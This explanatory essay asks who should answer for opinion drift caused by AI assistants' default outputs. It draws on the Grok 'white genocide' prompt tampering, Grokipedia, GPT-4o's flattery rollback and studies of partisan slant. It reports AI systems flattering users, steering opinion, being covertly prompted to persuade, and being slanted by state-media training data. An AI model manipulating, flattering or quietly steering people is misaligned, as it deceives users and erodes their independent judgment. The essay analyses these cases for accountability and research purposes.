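# Who should answer when the default outputs of AI assistants shift public opinion

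## What opinion drift from default outputs is, and the kinds of responsibility at stake

Much of the public now asks AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude about history, politics and public affairs. The choice of facts, their order and the wording can give the answers a slant that nobody asked for. When many people read similar answers, public opinion may shift even though no one set out to persuade anyone. People disagree about who should answer for such a shift. They dispute facts, such as how large the effect is and whether anyone can trace it, as well as what "answer for" means.

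Suppose a student asks a chatbot about the Seattle general strike of February 1919, when some 65,000 workers stopped work for about five days. The chatbot gives an accurate summary that opens with shipyard workers whose pay the government had held down during the war, describes the kitchens that strikers ran to feed the city, and mentions that the strike passed without violence. An equally accurate summary could have opened with the mayor's talk of revolution and ended with the unions going back to work with nothing gained. The student comes away slightly more sympathetic to the strikers and has no reason to notice the change. Many other people ask the same few systems similar questions and read similar summaries. Researchers have recreated this situation on a small scale in an experiment.

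*Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) points to the same concentration. Most people who use language models use one of a handful, so an update to how those models present belief-laden material could shift a whole public's beliefs in the same direction. The paper is conceptual and reports no measurements, but it offers a useful test. A belief depends on a machine only if the model's framing or recommendation was a non-trivial cause of the person adopting it. A belief can meet that test even when the person feels they reached it entirely on their own.

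On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects on the social network X. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) describes one such reply to a baseball podcast that had asked for a shortstop's statistics. xAI said that at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the bot's prompt, the standing instructions that an operator places ahead of every conversation. The new text directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, against the company's policies.

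xAI did not name who changed the prompt. It admitted that the change had bypassed its review process and promised checks to stop employees from altering the prompt on their own, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). That promise suggests an insider made the change. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that xAI also did not disclose what had happened to the staff involved.

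Even so, Grok is the easy case because its output came from an instruction that had a time of day attached and that xAI could delete. The output was also so out of place that users spotted it within hours. The strike summary has no such instruction to find or delete, and it contains no false sentences.

### Default outputs and two sources of bias

A default output is the answer an assistant gives when neither the user nor the deployer has asked it to take a side. The deployer is the organisation that builds a model into a product and chooses the model's instructions and settings there. The developer is the company that trains the model and sets its general behaviour. One company can be both, as xAI was with Grok.

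Slant in a default output is latent bias, which comes from how the developer made the model, not from an instruction to persuade. Grok's outburst was prompted bias, which comes from an instruction to favour a side. A deployer could prompt bias less clumsily by giving a chatbot hidden instructions to argue for a cause whenever the conversation allows it. This is known as stealth persuasion, and users might never notice it.

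Default outputs are harder to distinguish from requested ones once an assistant remembers what its user has told it. For *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy had 160 ChatGPT users in five US states ask the same election questions from their own accounts just before the November 2026 midterms, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI judges from different companies scored each answer for partisan slant. With memory on, answers moved a little towards the participant's own party. Only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice made an outright recommendation, and in a preliminary analysis the researchers traced the difference mostly to emphasis. None of the questions asked for a partisan answer, so these still count as default outputs with a latent bias, even though the bias varies by user.

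### What counts as drift

Opinion drift is the difference between the distribution of opinions in a population and what it would have been under other defaults. The comparison is needed because the student would have learned about the strike somehow. The alternative used for comparison, called the baseline, could be an encyclopedia, a search engine, a differently trained model, or no AI at all. The same summary might lean towards the strikers compared with an encyclopedia entry and away from them compared with a union's own history, so nobody can check a claim of drift without knowing the baseline.

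Opinions can drift in several ways. In this hypothetical example, five readers rate how justified the strikers were on a scale from 0 to 10. The last column gives the standard deviation (SD), which measures how spread out the ratings are.

| Case | Ratings | Mean | SD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 2, 4, 5, 6, 8 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| Directional shift: everyone ends 0.2 higher | 2.2, 4.2, 5.2, 6.2, 8.2 | 5.2 | 2.0 |
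| Convergence: everyone ends halfway to 5 | 3.5, 4.5, 5, 5.5, 6.5 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| Both: everyone ends halfway to 6 | 4, 5, 5.5, 6, 7 | 5.5 | 1.0 |
| Widening: each side ends 0.2 further out | 1.8, 3.8, 5, 6.2, 8.2 | 5.0 | 2.2 |

A directional shift moves the average opinion one way. Convergence, which many researchers call homogenization, narrows the spread of opinions whether or not the average moves. A pollster who published only averages would miss the convergence in the table, even though the readers disagree half as much as they would have otherwise. The last row shows what one would expect if answers like those in the Princeton audit persuaded people, because each side would hear slightly more of what it already thought.

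### Reading effect sizes

Researchers usually report the size of an opinion change in standard deviations (SDs), which lets them compare questions with different scales. The SD is the square root of the average squared distance of the ratings from their mean. For the five baseline readers, the distances are −3, −1, 0, 1 and 3, their squares average 4, and the SD is 2. The directional shift of 0.2 points is therefore 0.1 SD.

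To turn that into something like votes, assume that attitudes follow a bell curve and that people answer "yes" when their attitude lies above some cut-off. If the public is evenly split, the cut-off sits at the mean, where the curve is thickest. A push of 0.1 SD for everybody then raises the "yes" share from 50% to Φ(0.1), about 54%, where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. So 0.1 SD is worth about 4 percentage points near an even split. It is worth less on lopsided questions: where only 10% agree, the same push brings the figure to about 12%. (Researchers who code "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0 get a slightly different conversion. The SD at an even split is then 0.5, which makes 0.1 SD equal to 5 points.)

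In the Princeton audit, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's side, which the researchers convert to roughly 0.08 of a point on a seven-point scale. That standard deviation describes variation among the answers. The audit did not measure how far any reader's opinion moved.

### How many people ask

A four-point shift would decide many elections, but the shift would be that large only if everyone read the slanted answers. The Center for Information Technology Policy gives estimates ranging from 8% to 40% for the share of US adults who had used AI for election information in 2026. If only that share read the slanted answers and nobody else moved, the overall shift would be between about 0.3 and 1.6 points.

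The low figure, 8%, comes from the Pew Research Center, and the 40% comes from the National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center. Pew surveyed 5,273 adults in mid-October about their current use of chatbots for the 2026 elections (Van Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*). The share was 11% among adults under 50 and 4% among older adults, according to the Fingerlakes1.com article *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026). Four in ten of all the chatbot users, or about 3% of all adults, wanted suggestions on how to choose a candidate.

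Most of the distance between such figures probably comes from the questions. "Politics" takes in more than "the 2026 elections", and "ever" takes in more than "now". When pollsters asked how often people use language models to inform themselves about politics, 53% answered "never" in Verasight's *Few Americans use large language models to get political information* (2025), which leaves nearly half the public as users. Yet about 14% of adults did so less than once a month. The firm's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) puts the "never" group at roughly 56% in April 2026, so there is no sign of a surge in that measure. Asking about plans gives another number again: 15% of registered voters expected in May to seek political information from chatbots, according to caucusai (2026), in *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*

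*The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots Has Ticked Up* (Haner, 2026) reports that 15% of adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes in August 2026, up from 9% a year earlier. Another 20% chose "rarely", so a headline based on the same survey could put the share at 15% or 35%.

None of these questions would cover the student, who was asking about 1919. The 42% of adults who use chatbots to search for information of any kind (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*) may be the better guide to exposure to drift from default outputs. Many more people see AI text without opening a chatbot. In Eddy (2026), *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*, 77% of adults report seeing such summaries at least sometimes. These summaries are also default outputs, and they appear at the top of the results page without the reader asking for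 them.

### Who decides what

Several parties shaped the strike summary before the student read it. The people who wrote the training text, among them historians, journalists and volunteer encyclopedia editors, decided what to write about 1919, mostly with no thought of a chatbot. What they leave out also affects the answers people get. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) followed a West Virginia voter through an evening with ChatGPT. The voter got a list of one Senate candidate's positions on immigration and almost nothing on her opponent's. This difference in emphasis arose because the opponent had published less detail, not because an editor chose it.

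The next group is the raters, whom a developer pays to compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. Training then makes the preferred sort of answer more likely. A rater who finds the sympathetic account of the strike clearer or kinder makes such accounts slightly more likely each time they choose one. The developer chooses the training data, writes the raters' guidelines, and decides which slants to test for and when the model is fit to release. The deployer sets the instructions and chooses the sources the assistant may search and features such as memory, so a homework app and a news site could get quite different summaries from the same model.

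The user decides what to ask, whether to ask for opposing views, and how much of the answer to believe or repeat. Regulators decide what the companies must disclose or test, and whether anyone is liable for any resulting harm. They can also choose not to intervene.

### Five senses of "responsible"

People mean different things when they call one of these parties responsible, and arguments about AI and public opinion often switch between these meanings. Causal responsibility is the weakest kind. It means only that a party contributed to the outcome, as a storm contributes to a flood. Everyone who shaped the strike summary has some causal responsibility, but that alone has no moral implications. Blame adds that the party did wrong and deserves censure for it.

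Answerability means being the party that others may rightly ask to explain and justify an outcome, whether or not that party is to blame. For example, a government minister answers in parliament for a blunder in her department that she learned about from the newspapers. Legal liability is whatever a court or regulator can impose, and it does not always match blame. A careful manufacturer may owe damages for a defective product, and plenty of blameworthy conduct is lawful. Forward-looking responsibility is a duty to prevent or repair an outcome, regardless of past blame. For example, a city has to clear a road after a landslide that nobody caused.

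The Grok episode shows how far these kinds of responsibility can separate. The cause was clear within two days. xAI partly answered for the episode by publishing an account of what had changed and when. It also took on forward-looking duties, which SpaceDaily lists as public system prompts, a revised review process and a round-the-clock monitoring team. No one was publicly blamed by name.

Users are also answerable for their own beliefs. Guingrich and colleagues adopt a view on which believing something means taking a stance one is answerable for, even if the belief formed without deliberate choice. The student can fairly be asked why she thinks the strikers were in the right, though it would be odd to ask her why average opinion moved nationally.

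### When blame is fair

Philosophers since Aristotle have tied blame to two conditions. The party must have had control over what happened, meaning that it could have changed the outcome by acting differently. It must also have known what it was doing, or at least have been in a position to know. Neither condition requires intent, so a party can be to blame for shifting public opinion even if it never meant to persuade anyone. For example, a driver who glances at his phone and hits a cyclist intended no harm and did not know the cyclist was there, but we blame him for negligence because he could have watched the road and should have known the risk.

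Blame then depends on what someone "should have known". Some philosophers object to stretching the knowledge condition this far, and hold that carelessness deserves blame only when it traces back to a moment when the person knowingly took a risk. The Grok case might meet even that stricter test. xAI had blamed an unauthorized prompt change for an earlier incident in February 2025 (The Decoder, 2025), so by May it had reason to think its safeguards could fail.

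Both conditions are harder to meet for the strike summary. The historian had no control over the chatbot, and the rater had no view of the population. The developer looks like a better candidate, since it can test for slant and retrain the model. On its election page, quoted by NPR, OpenAI commits to monitoring bias so that ChatGPT stays politically neutral, so it can hardly call slant unforeseeable. But knowing that models can lean is different from knowing that this model leans this way on this strike. Control is also a problem, because every summary has to open with something, and it isn't obvious which opening would have been neutral. Outsiders are badly placed to judge any of this because companies do not disclose how they train their commercial models or choose sources, as Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR. Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap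 when an outcome seems to call for someone to blame but no party meets both conditions.

The main positions differ over who should answer for the drift. One holds developers responsible, because they set the defaults that every product inherits and are best able to test them. Another holds deployers responsible, because they choose the instructions, sources and audience of the product people use. A third holds users responsible, because adults answer for what they believe after reading a chatbot just as they do after reading a newspaper. Others think no one is to blame, since no single party both controlled the drift and could have foreseen its direction. Still others would give each party duties to measure, disclose and correct drift, whoever caused it, instead of assigning blame.

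## The case that developers should answer

The case for holding developers answerable rests on five claims.

1. Developers shape default outputs.
2. They can foresee that defaults will influence people on a large scale.
3. They can test the defaults for slant.
4. They earn money when people use their models.
5. There are few of them, so each one's choices reach a large part of the public.

If all five hold, developers look like the ones the public should ask to explain and correct opinion drift. But the claims support different kinds of responsibility. Control and foresight are the two conditions for blame, and a company that could have tested its model but didn't resembles the driver looking at his phone. Profit and the small number of developers have little to do with blame. A town's only pharmacy isn't to blame for a drug's hidden defect just because it makes money on every prescription,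 but its position does make it a sensible place to put up a warning.

### Where a slant gets in

Developers start by training a model to predict the next word in a very large collection of text, a stage called pretraining. Most commercial developers keep these collections private, but the Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data for its model OLMo 2. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) used software to label the political orientation of documents in large random samples of that data. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones, and the prevailing stance in the data correlated strongly with the stance models took on policy questions.

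That correlation does not show that the documents caused the lean. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Propaganda is Already Influencing Large Language Models*, tested this by training an open model further on Chinese state media. The model then gave more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions. So a government can slant a model by filling the web with its own text, and the developer may never notice. The developer still decides what to collect, what to filter out and how heavily to weight each source, but no one can read trillions of words to check what they imply about labour history.

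The raters who compare pairs of answers can add a lean of their own, and the training that follows can magnify it. Suppose raters shown a sympathetic and an unsympathetic summary of the Seattle strike pick the sympathetic one 52% of the time. The standard method gives each answer a score r such that

P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

A 52% preference corresponds to a score gap of ln(0.52/0.48), or about 0.08. Training then favours high-scoring answers, while a penalty of strength β holds the model close to where it started. In the ideal case, training multiplies each answer's probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the model began by writing the two versions equally often and β is 0.1, a common value in published research, it ends up writing the sympathetic version 69% of the time. With β at 0.05 the figure is 83%. The two-point lean came from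 the raters, but the developer chose β. (Real scores mix many qualities, so a lean this small might also disappear among them.)

The best-documented case of feedback going wrong concerns flattery, not politics. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, using an extra training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The model became so flattering that the company withdrew the update within days. The following week, OpenAI admitted that some expert testers had found the model's behaviour slightly off. Its launch checks did not include a test for flattery, and it went ahead because its other results looked good. The law scholar Kevin Frazier (2026), in *Interpreting Claude’s Constitution*, blames the system prompt, but OpenAI attributed the problem mainly to the training signals.

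Developers also write down how they want a model to behave and train towards that text. Anthropic calls its version a constitution, and *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says that its content "directly shapes" the behaviour of the company's Claude models. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, as a target, usually up to three months ahead of what the company's models do. OpenAI also released test scenarios on which its newer models comply more often than its older ones, although it attributes a small part of the gain to judging old models by newer rules. A commentator in ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude* is unconvinced that such texts work, citing a lack of evidence that they reliably produce safe outputs. Even a rule that works perfectly leaves a lot open,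 since developers can require neutral terminology without settling whether the shipyard workers' pay or the mayor's fear of revolution comes first.

Developers have the most direct control over the system prompt, which was the source of Grok's "white genocide" replies. In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic remarks, including praise of Hitler, until xAI removed lines from its instructions about telling it like it is and not being afraid to offend people who are politically correct. This episode is closer to a default slant because no instruction named a political position to defend. xAI blamed the instructions and said the underlying model was not at fault.

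When assistants search the web, their answers also depend on the choice of sources. For *AI's Got News for You* (2026), the Institute for Public Policy Research, a British think tank, asked four AI tools 100 news questions. The Guardian, whose owner has a licensing deal with OpenAI, was a source for more than half of ChatGPT's answers, while the BBC, which had blocked OpenAI's crawler, was a source for none. Publishers therefore share control over what assistants read, since they decide whether to license their work or withhold it.

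### What changed when Grok wrote an encyclopedia

Grokipedia offers a rare chance to see a developer's choices at work across thousands of topics. xAI launched the encyclopedia, which its Grok model writes, in October 2025, and Musk promised that it would fix the left-leaning bias he saw in Wikipedia. Starting from Wikipedia's most-edited English pages, Saeedeh Mohammadi, Taha Yasseri and their colleagues in Dublin compared 17,790 Grokipedia articles with the Wikipedia articles on the same topics. Their study, *Selective divergence between Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2026), compared writing style, structure and the political orientation of the news sources cited.

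Many of the Grokipedia articles stayed close to Wikipedia's, but the other 66% differed more. They were longer and more complex, and cited fewer references, according to Trinity College Dublin's *Grokipedia selectively drawing on more right-leaning news sources, new study* (2026). Overall, Grokipedia drew on left-leaning news sources about as much as Wikipedia did, but it cited consistently more right-leaning sources on religion, history, literature and art. An article on the Seattle strike would fall under history.

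This is decent evidence that a developer's choice of system and sources can change what readers find on the same topic. But Musk, xAI's owner, had announced which way Grokipedia should move, and across most of it the sources did not move that way. That suggests developers can influence slant, but only imprecisely. The comparison cannot separate the effects of the model, the sources and the editing process, because Grokipedia differs from Wikipedia in all three. The lean of the citations is also only a rough guide to the lean of the text, since a right-leaning source can support a neutral sentence. And because Musk stated his aim, Grokipedia is an imperfect model of a slant that nobody intended.

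Mohammadi points out in the university's announcement of the study that Wikipedia's editors contest bias in public, whereas the perspective of AI-written text can shift without clear accountability. A reader who thinks Wikipedia's article on the strike is unfair to the mayor can look up who wrote the disputed paragraph and argue with them. If a chatbot wrote the summary, only people who work for the company that developed it can explain it.

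### Control after release

Developers can keep changing a chatbot after its release. *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (Voinea, Register and colleagues, 2026), a philosophical paper about chatbots and self-harm or violence, compares their control with a novelist's and a video game studio's. Goethe could not revise the copies of *The Sorrows of Young Werther* that readers already owned when people linked the novel to a wave of suicides. A studio can patch a game after release, though players find ways around its rules. AI companies have less control over content than a studio does, because users steer the conversation, but they can update the model, add warnings and monitor its use. The paper concludes that the companies are morally responsible for broadly foreseeable harms even though they can't control outputs perfectly.

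Their argument applies only partly to opinion. Blame never required perfect control, so the point about updates also holds for slant. The point about monitoring is harder to transfer. If a user tells a chatbot that he wants to hurt himself, the warning sign is in that one conversation. The strike summary looks fine in every log, and its slant shows up only when someone compares many answers with an alternative. A developer can make that comparison, but it has to do so deliberately.

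### What developers write about their influence

Developers can't easily excuse themselves by saying nobody could have known that defaults might influence a whole public, because their own publications discuss this influence. As early as February 2025, OpenAI described AI tools as "increasingly shaping discourse". Askell and colleagues write that because Claude talks with so many people at once, nudging them towards its own views could have "an outsized effect on society" compared with one person doing the same. They want Claude to favour approaches that help people reason well and that avoid "a homogenization of views".

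The constitution, published in January 2026, also sets political defaults. Anthropic wants people across the political spectrum to see Claude as fair, and asks Claude to give balanced information, use neutral terms and present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. Like most professionals who deal with the public, Claude should generally not volunteer political opinions. Anthropic's web page for *Claude's Constitution* still carried a nearly identical preface in late November 2026.

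Two less prominent passages matter more for the strike summary. One lists selective emphasis among the ways of creating a false impression that Claude should never try to use. This rule covers only what Claude tries to do, and no one tried to mislead the student. The other passage distinguishes outputs that someone requested from those that rest on Claude's own judgment, and generally holds the unrequested ones to a higher standard. Askell and colleagues consider a financial adviser who spontaneously moves a client's money into bad investments more culpable than one who does so on the client's instructions. Default slant is unrequested, so by this reasoning it is worse than the same slant in a one-sided essay that a user requested. But the passage is about how Claude should behave, and Anthropic does not extend the comparison to its own culpability.

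OpenAI's rules have a similar limit. The Model Spec that OpenAI (2025) published in October forbids the assistant from steering users "in pursuit of an agenda of its own", and counts selective emphasis and the omission of viewpoints as steering. But a summary's emphasis can be lopsided without any agenda behind it. A separate rule on objectivity fits better because it concerns the answer itself. It calls for describing significant views fairly and giving each one attention in proportion to how widely people accept it and how strong the evidence for it is. For a strike in 1919, someone still has to decide whose acceptance counts, since historians, union members and the general public might accept each view to different degrees.

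OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (29 October 2026) has since reorganised the Spec around five values. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compares the old and new texts and finds them philosophically and practically similar. One addition Mowshowitz quotes is a warning that a model which privately decides "what future society should choose" undermines human agency.

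### Whether such statements accept responsibility

These documents accept some kinds of responsibility but not others. Anthropic accepts causal responsibility when it describes its text as shaping Claude's behaviour. OpenAI accepts some answerability by calling the Spec a transparency and accountability tool, which lets outsiders tell "whether a behavior is a bug or a feature". It also accepts forward-looking responsibility. It says that training can inadvertently teach a model to break the Spec, and it treats such cases as serious bugs, to fix by changing either the model or the Spec. Calling a slant a bug commits the company to acting on it without conceding that anyone did wrong. Because the company can change the Spec, it could in principle resolve a complaint about slant by rewriting the standard.

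OpenAI's firmest promise covers only prompted bias, the kind seen in Grok. The company promises never to use system messages "to intentionally compromise objectivity" in its own products, such as ChatGPT. Mowshowitz reports that the October 2026 update left this and the other "red line" principles unchanged. Latent bias falls under OpenAI's softer commitment to fix bugs.

Anthropic says in its constitution that it takes "full responsibility" for its actions, but the statement is general and appears in a passage about developing AI under competition, limited time and immature science. Reading it as accepting blame for changes in public opinion would be a stretch. The company also passes some responsibility to operators, its word for deployers. Frazier quotes a clause under which they "take on responsibility" for appropriate use of Claude on their platforms.

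Developers also need someone to answer to. Frazier objects that Anthropic wrote its constitution unilaterally, without a public mandate, and asks whom the AI is accountable to if people contest its principles. A company that writes the standard, tests its own compliance and decides what to publish mostly answers to itself. It also has a conflict of interest on subjects where a slant in the defaults could benefit it directly. The University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* quotes a critique questioning how Claude's expected loyalty to Anthropic would affect its answers to researchers who are examining the company, or to users comparing Claude with its competitors.

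Using these statements as evidence of foresight gives critics a case against developers that publish their worries about mass influence, but not against competitors that stay silent. If blame depended only on what companies had admitted, lawyers would soon advise them to admit less. The better standard is what a competent developer should know. Once two of the largest companies have discussed the risk in public, a third can hardly claim to have been unaware of it.

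### Testing, profit and small numbers

Developers can test for slant, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have published political bias tests. It is harder to say how much testing one can fairly expect. OpenAI acknowledges that no training process can cover all the rare situations that come up in real use. Tests can't cover them all either, and probably nobody has written one for the Seattle strike. But a developer, unlike outsiders, can sample the questions people really ask, so it could find out whether its summaries of labour disputes lean one way on average without having thought of Seattle in advance. It therefore seems fair to blame a developer for never checking a subject that millions of people ask about, but harsh to blame it for one odd paragraph.

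The profit claim is true but has limited force. Askell and colleagues call Claude central to Anthropic's commercial success, but Anthropic earns money from people using Claude whichever way its history summaries lean, so profit isn't a motive for slanting them. The exception is a slant that keeps customers happy, such as the small tilt towards the user's own party that the Princeton researchers found when ChatGPT's memory was on. OpenAI has promised not to optimise answers for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit the user, which suggests that it sees the temptation. Otherwise, the profit claim mainly supports the principle that, in fairness, whoever gains from an activity should help pay for keeping it safe. Developers could reasonably be asked to pay for audits of default outputs on that basis.

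The small number of developers gives each of them the reach that Guingrich and colleagues described. It also makes correction easy, since one fix reaches all of that developer's users. Models with downloadable weights are an exception, because others can retrain them or run old versions for years, and the developer cannot recall the copies. The developer's control over these models lies almost entirely in what it does before release, so most of its responsibility should lie there too.

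### Influence without intent

Developers could still reply that nobody was manipulated, because nobody set out to persuade anyone. The account of manipulation in Michael Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation: Sometimes Hidden, Always Careless* (2022) weakens this reply. Klenk, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, rejects the common view that manipulation has to be hidden and defines it as a kind of careless influence. The manipulator wants someone to think, feel or do something, and picks a method to bring that about without caring whether it shows the person any reasons to do so.

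A charity might put a crying child on its leaflets because that picture raised the most money. On Klenk's account, the charity has manipulated its donors if it would have used the picture whether or not they learned anything about the need from it. This holds even if the picture is genuine, the need is real, and the charity doesn't lie or wish anyone harm.

Preference training can work much like the charity's test of leaflets. If the sympathetic opening won because raters liked it, and nobody at the company cared whether it gave readers a fair idea of the reasons on each side, the influence was careless in Klenk's sense. But his definition also requires an aim, and the developer aimed for answers that people would find helpful and trust, not for sympathy with strikers. Whether this meets the definition depends on how broadly one describes the aim.

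A developer that trained for balance and checked the results would not be careless at all, even if some slant survived.

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) examine the system rather than the company. They find that accounts of manipulation draw on four characteristics, which the table applies to the strike summary.

| Mark | Question | The strike summary |
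| --- | --- | --- |
| Incentive | Does training reward the system for changing the person? | Probably not, since raters reward answers they like, whether or not their views change |
| Intent | Does the system act as if it chose its words to cause the change? | No sign of it |
| Covertness | Is the person unaware of how the system is trying to change them? | The student doesn't notice the slant, but there may be no attempt to notice |
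| Harm | Does the change leave the person worse off? | Disputed |

Carroll and colleagues propose calling a system manipulative if it acts as if it were pursuing an incentive to change someone, intentionally and covertly. The definition does not require harm, and "as if" lets them avoid deciding whether a machine has a mind. By this definition, the strike summary is probably not manipulation, while stealth persuasion clearly would be. Carroll and colleagues add that, without reliable ways to measure incentive, intent and covertness, no one can rule out that systems learn to manipulate people against their designers' wishes.

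The two accounts differ on the strike summary because Klenk looks for a lack of care and Carroll and colleagues look for something like a goal. Care seems more useful to examine when deciding whether to blame a company. A system could meet Carroll and colleagues' definition even though its designers had taken every precaution, and a careless company could release a slanted model that has no goals. Critics of developers don't need to settle what counts as "manipulation", because negligence is enough for blame.

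### Slants that nobody foresaw

Some slants come from training that looks politically neutral. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models, which score answers during training, on datasets meant to teach truthfulness. The reward models tended to lean left. A developer who only wanted to make a model more truthful could have shifted its politics with no warning that this would happen.

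That defence works only until such a result is public, because other developers then have reason to check. Foresight also doesn't have to be exact. A food company can't predict which batch will be contaminated, but it knows that some batch will be, so it tests them. Similarly, a developer that couldn't have guessed the direction of a slant can still be to blame for not looking, or for ignoring what its testers told it, as OpenAI came close to doing with GPT-4o. A developer that looked with reasonable care and missed the slant doesn't seem to be to blame, but it still has a duty to fix it.

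### If neutrality is impossible

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that no model can be free of political bias, because people disagree about what counts as neutral and bias enters through the data, the algorithms and users' interactions with the system. If they are right, it would be unfair to blame a developer merely because its model has some slant, since no developer could avoid it.

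Fisher and colleagues borrow from the philosopher Joseph Raz the idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and they don't excuse developers from pursuing it. They propose eight ways to approximate it. A model can, for instance, decline to answer, present several reasonable views, or be open about its bias. Another approach is to let individual models lean in different directions and seek balance across all the models people can choose from.

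Each of these has a drawback. Declining to discuss the strike would leave the student with nothing, and OpenAI's 2025 Spec counts refusing to engage with controversial topics as a form of steering. Presenting several views makes the answer longer and can give a weak view more credit than it deserves. A range of models with different slants helps only if people use more than one.

Since neutrality is impossible, developers can't be blamed merely for having a slant, but they can if it is larger than it reasonably had to be. And if no opening for the strike summary is neutral, the developer has to give reasons for the one it chose and can't defend it by calling it neutral.

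### Who would manage opinion

A more troubling objection is that making developers answer for public opinion gives them a reason to manage it. A company that expected criticism whenever opinion moved would want to track its users' beliefs and adjust its answers to keep those beliefs from changing. A few firms would then influence politics deliberately rather than accidentally. OpenAI has a related worry that if it trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on its view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

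Governments might manage default outputs instead of developers. China's 2023 rules for generative AI require outputs to reflect "core socialist values". In the United States, an executive order of July 2025 told federal agencies to buy only language models that meet its standard of ideological neutrality. If neutrality is impossible, as Fisher and colleagues argue, a government that enforces it has to choose which slant to call neutral.

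The best approach is to hold developers responsible for what their models say, not for what the public ends up believing, just as a newspaper editor has to defend the front page but not the election result. Developers could explain how they chose their sources, which slants they tested for and what they did about any they found, without anyone setting a target for public opinion. This would address most of the worry about AI assistants shifting opinion in one direction.

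It would do much less to prevent opinions from converging. Suppose a model gave every student the same fair summary of the strike. The students' views might still end up closer together than if each had read a different book. A developer could prevent that by giving different students different summaries, but then it would be managing the range of opinion, and that power is the danger raised in the objection. Because it is hard to say what a developer should do in this case, it is hard to blame one for not doing it.

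Developers also can't answer alone for a default that someone else has switched off. Anthropic lets deployers turn off balanced perspectives on controversial topics, for example to provide one-sided material for debate practice. The deployer chooses this setting, and a student using the product may not know it exists.

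## The case that deployers or users should answer

One reason to hold deployers answerable is that they control settings such as the one that turns off balanced perspectives. A developer trains one model for thousands of products, while each deployer has to consider only its own and usually knows more about who will read the answers.

A single setting, such as web access, can change how an assistant handles politics. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d'Elon Musk* (2026) describes a study by Convovo and Cornell professor Tapan Parikh in which Grok recommended the Republican candidate in 92% of nearly 500 races. Without web access, Grok declined to choose in 27 of 30 cases. That sample is small, but the gap is too wide to be chance, and it suggests that Grok's recommendations depended heavily on its search results.

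A deployer's instructions also matter, though their effects can be hard to predict. *Value Leakage* (2026) measured how often the values of Anthropic's Claude Opus models biased their answers, both without a system prompt and with several different ones. The system prompt from claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, cut the bias by more than half in Opus 4.6 and 4.7. A plain instruction not to be biased reduced it in Opus 4.5 and 4.6 but had little effect on 4.7.

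*Position is Power* (2025) found that models gave more biased descriptions of demographic groups when the group appeared in the system prompt than when it appeared in the user's message. A deployer that describes its audience in the system prompt, as a homework app might, could therefore be changing the answers more than it realises.

### One line in the prompt on X

The most detailed evidence about a deployer's choices comes from X, where readers can press "Explain this post" and Grok adds a few short points of context. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) tested whether those points favour one side on abortion. They started with a research collection of 2016 tweets labelled by stance and kept only posts that were still online, with at most one per account. Balancing the two sides left 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts.

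X had published the prompt behind the button, so the team could give Grok the same instructions, with web search and X search turned on. They ran each post five times. Each answer contained three claims, for a total of 1,170, and another model, GPT-5.4, labelled each claim as pro-choice, pro-life or neutral.

When the post was pro-choice, 35% of Grok's claims supported it and 10% opposed it. When the post was pro-life, more than half supported it and only 4% opposed it. The team measured the gap as

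support bias = P(claim is pro-life, given a pro-life post) − P(claim is pro-choice, given a pro-choice post)

and estimated it at 0.24, with a 95% interval from 0.09 to 0.38. In other words, Grok backed pro-life posts about 24 percentage points more often than it backed pro-choice ones. A matching measure for claims that contradicted the post came to 0.04, also in the pro-life direction.

That gap alone doesn't show that the prompt was at fault, because the pro-life posts might have contained more statements that Grok could back up. So the team reran the same posts four times, each time leaving out one of the prompt's four guidelines on what makes a good explanation. The first guideline, which asks for directly relevant context, made the claims more neutral, while the fourth, which asks for scientific studies and data, made them less neutral.

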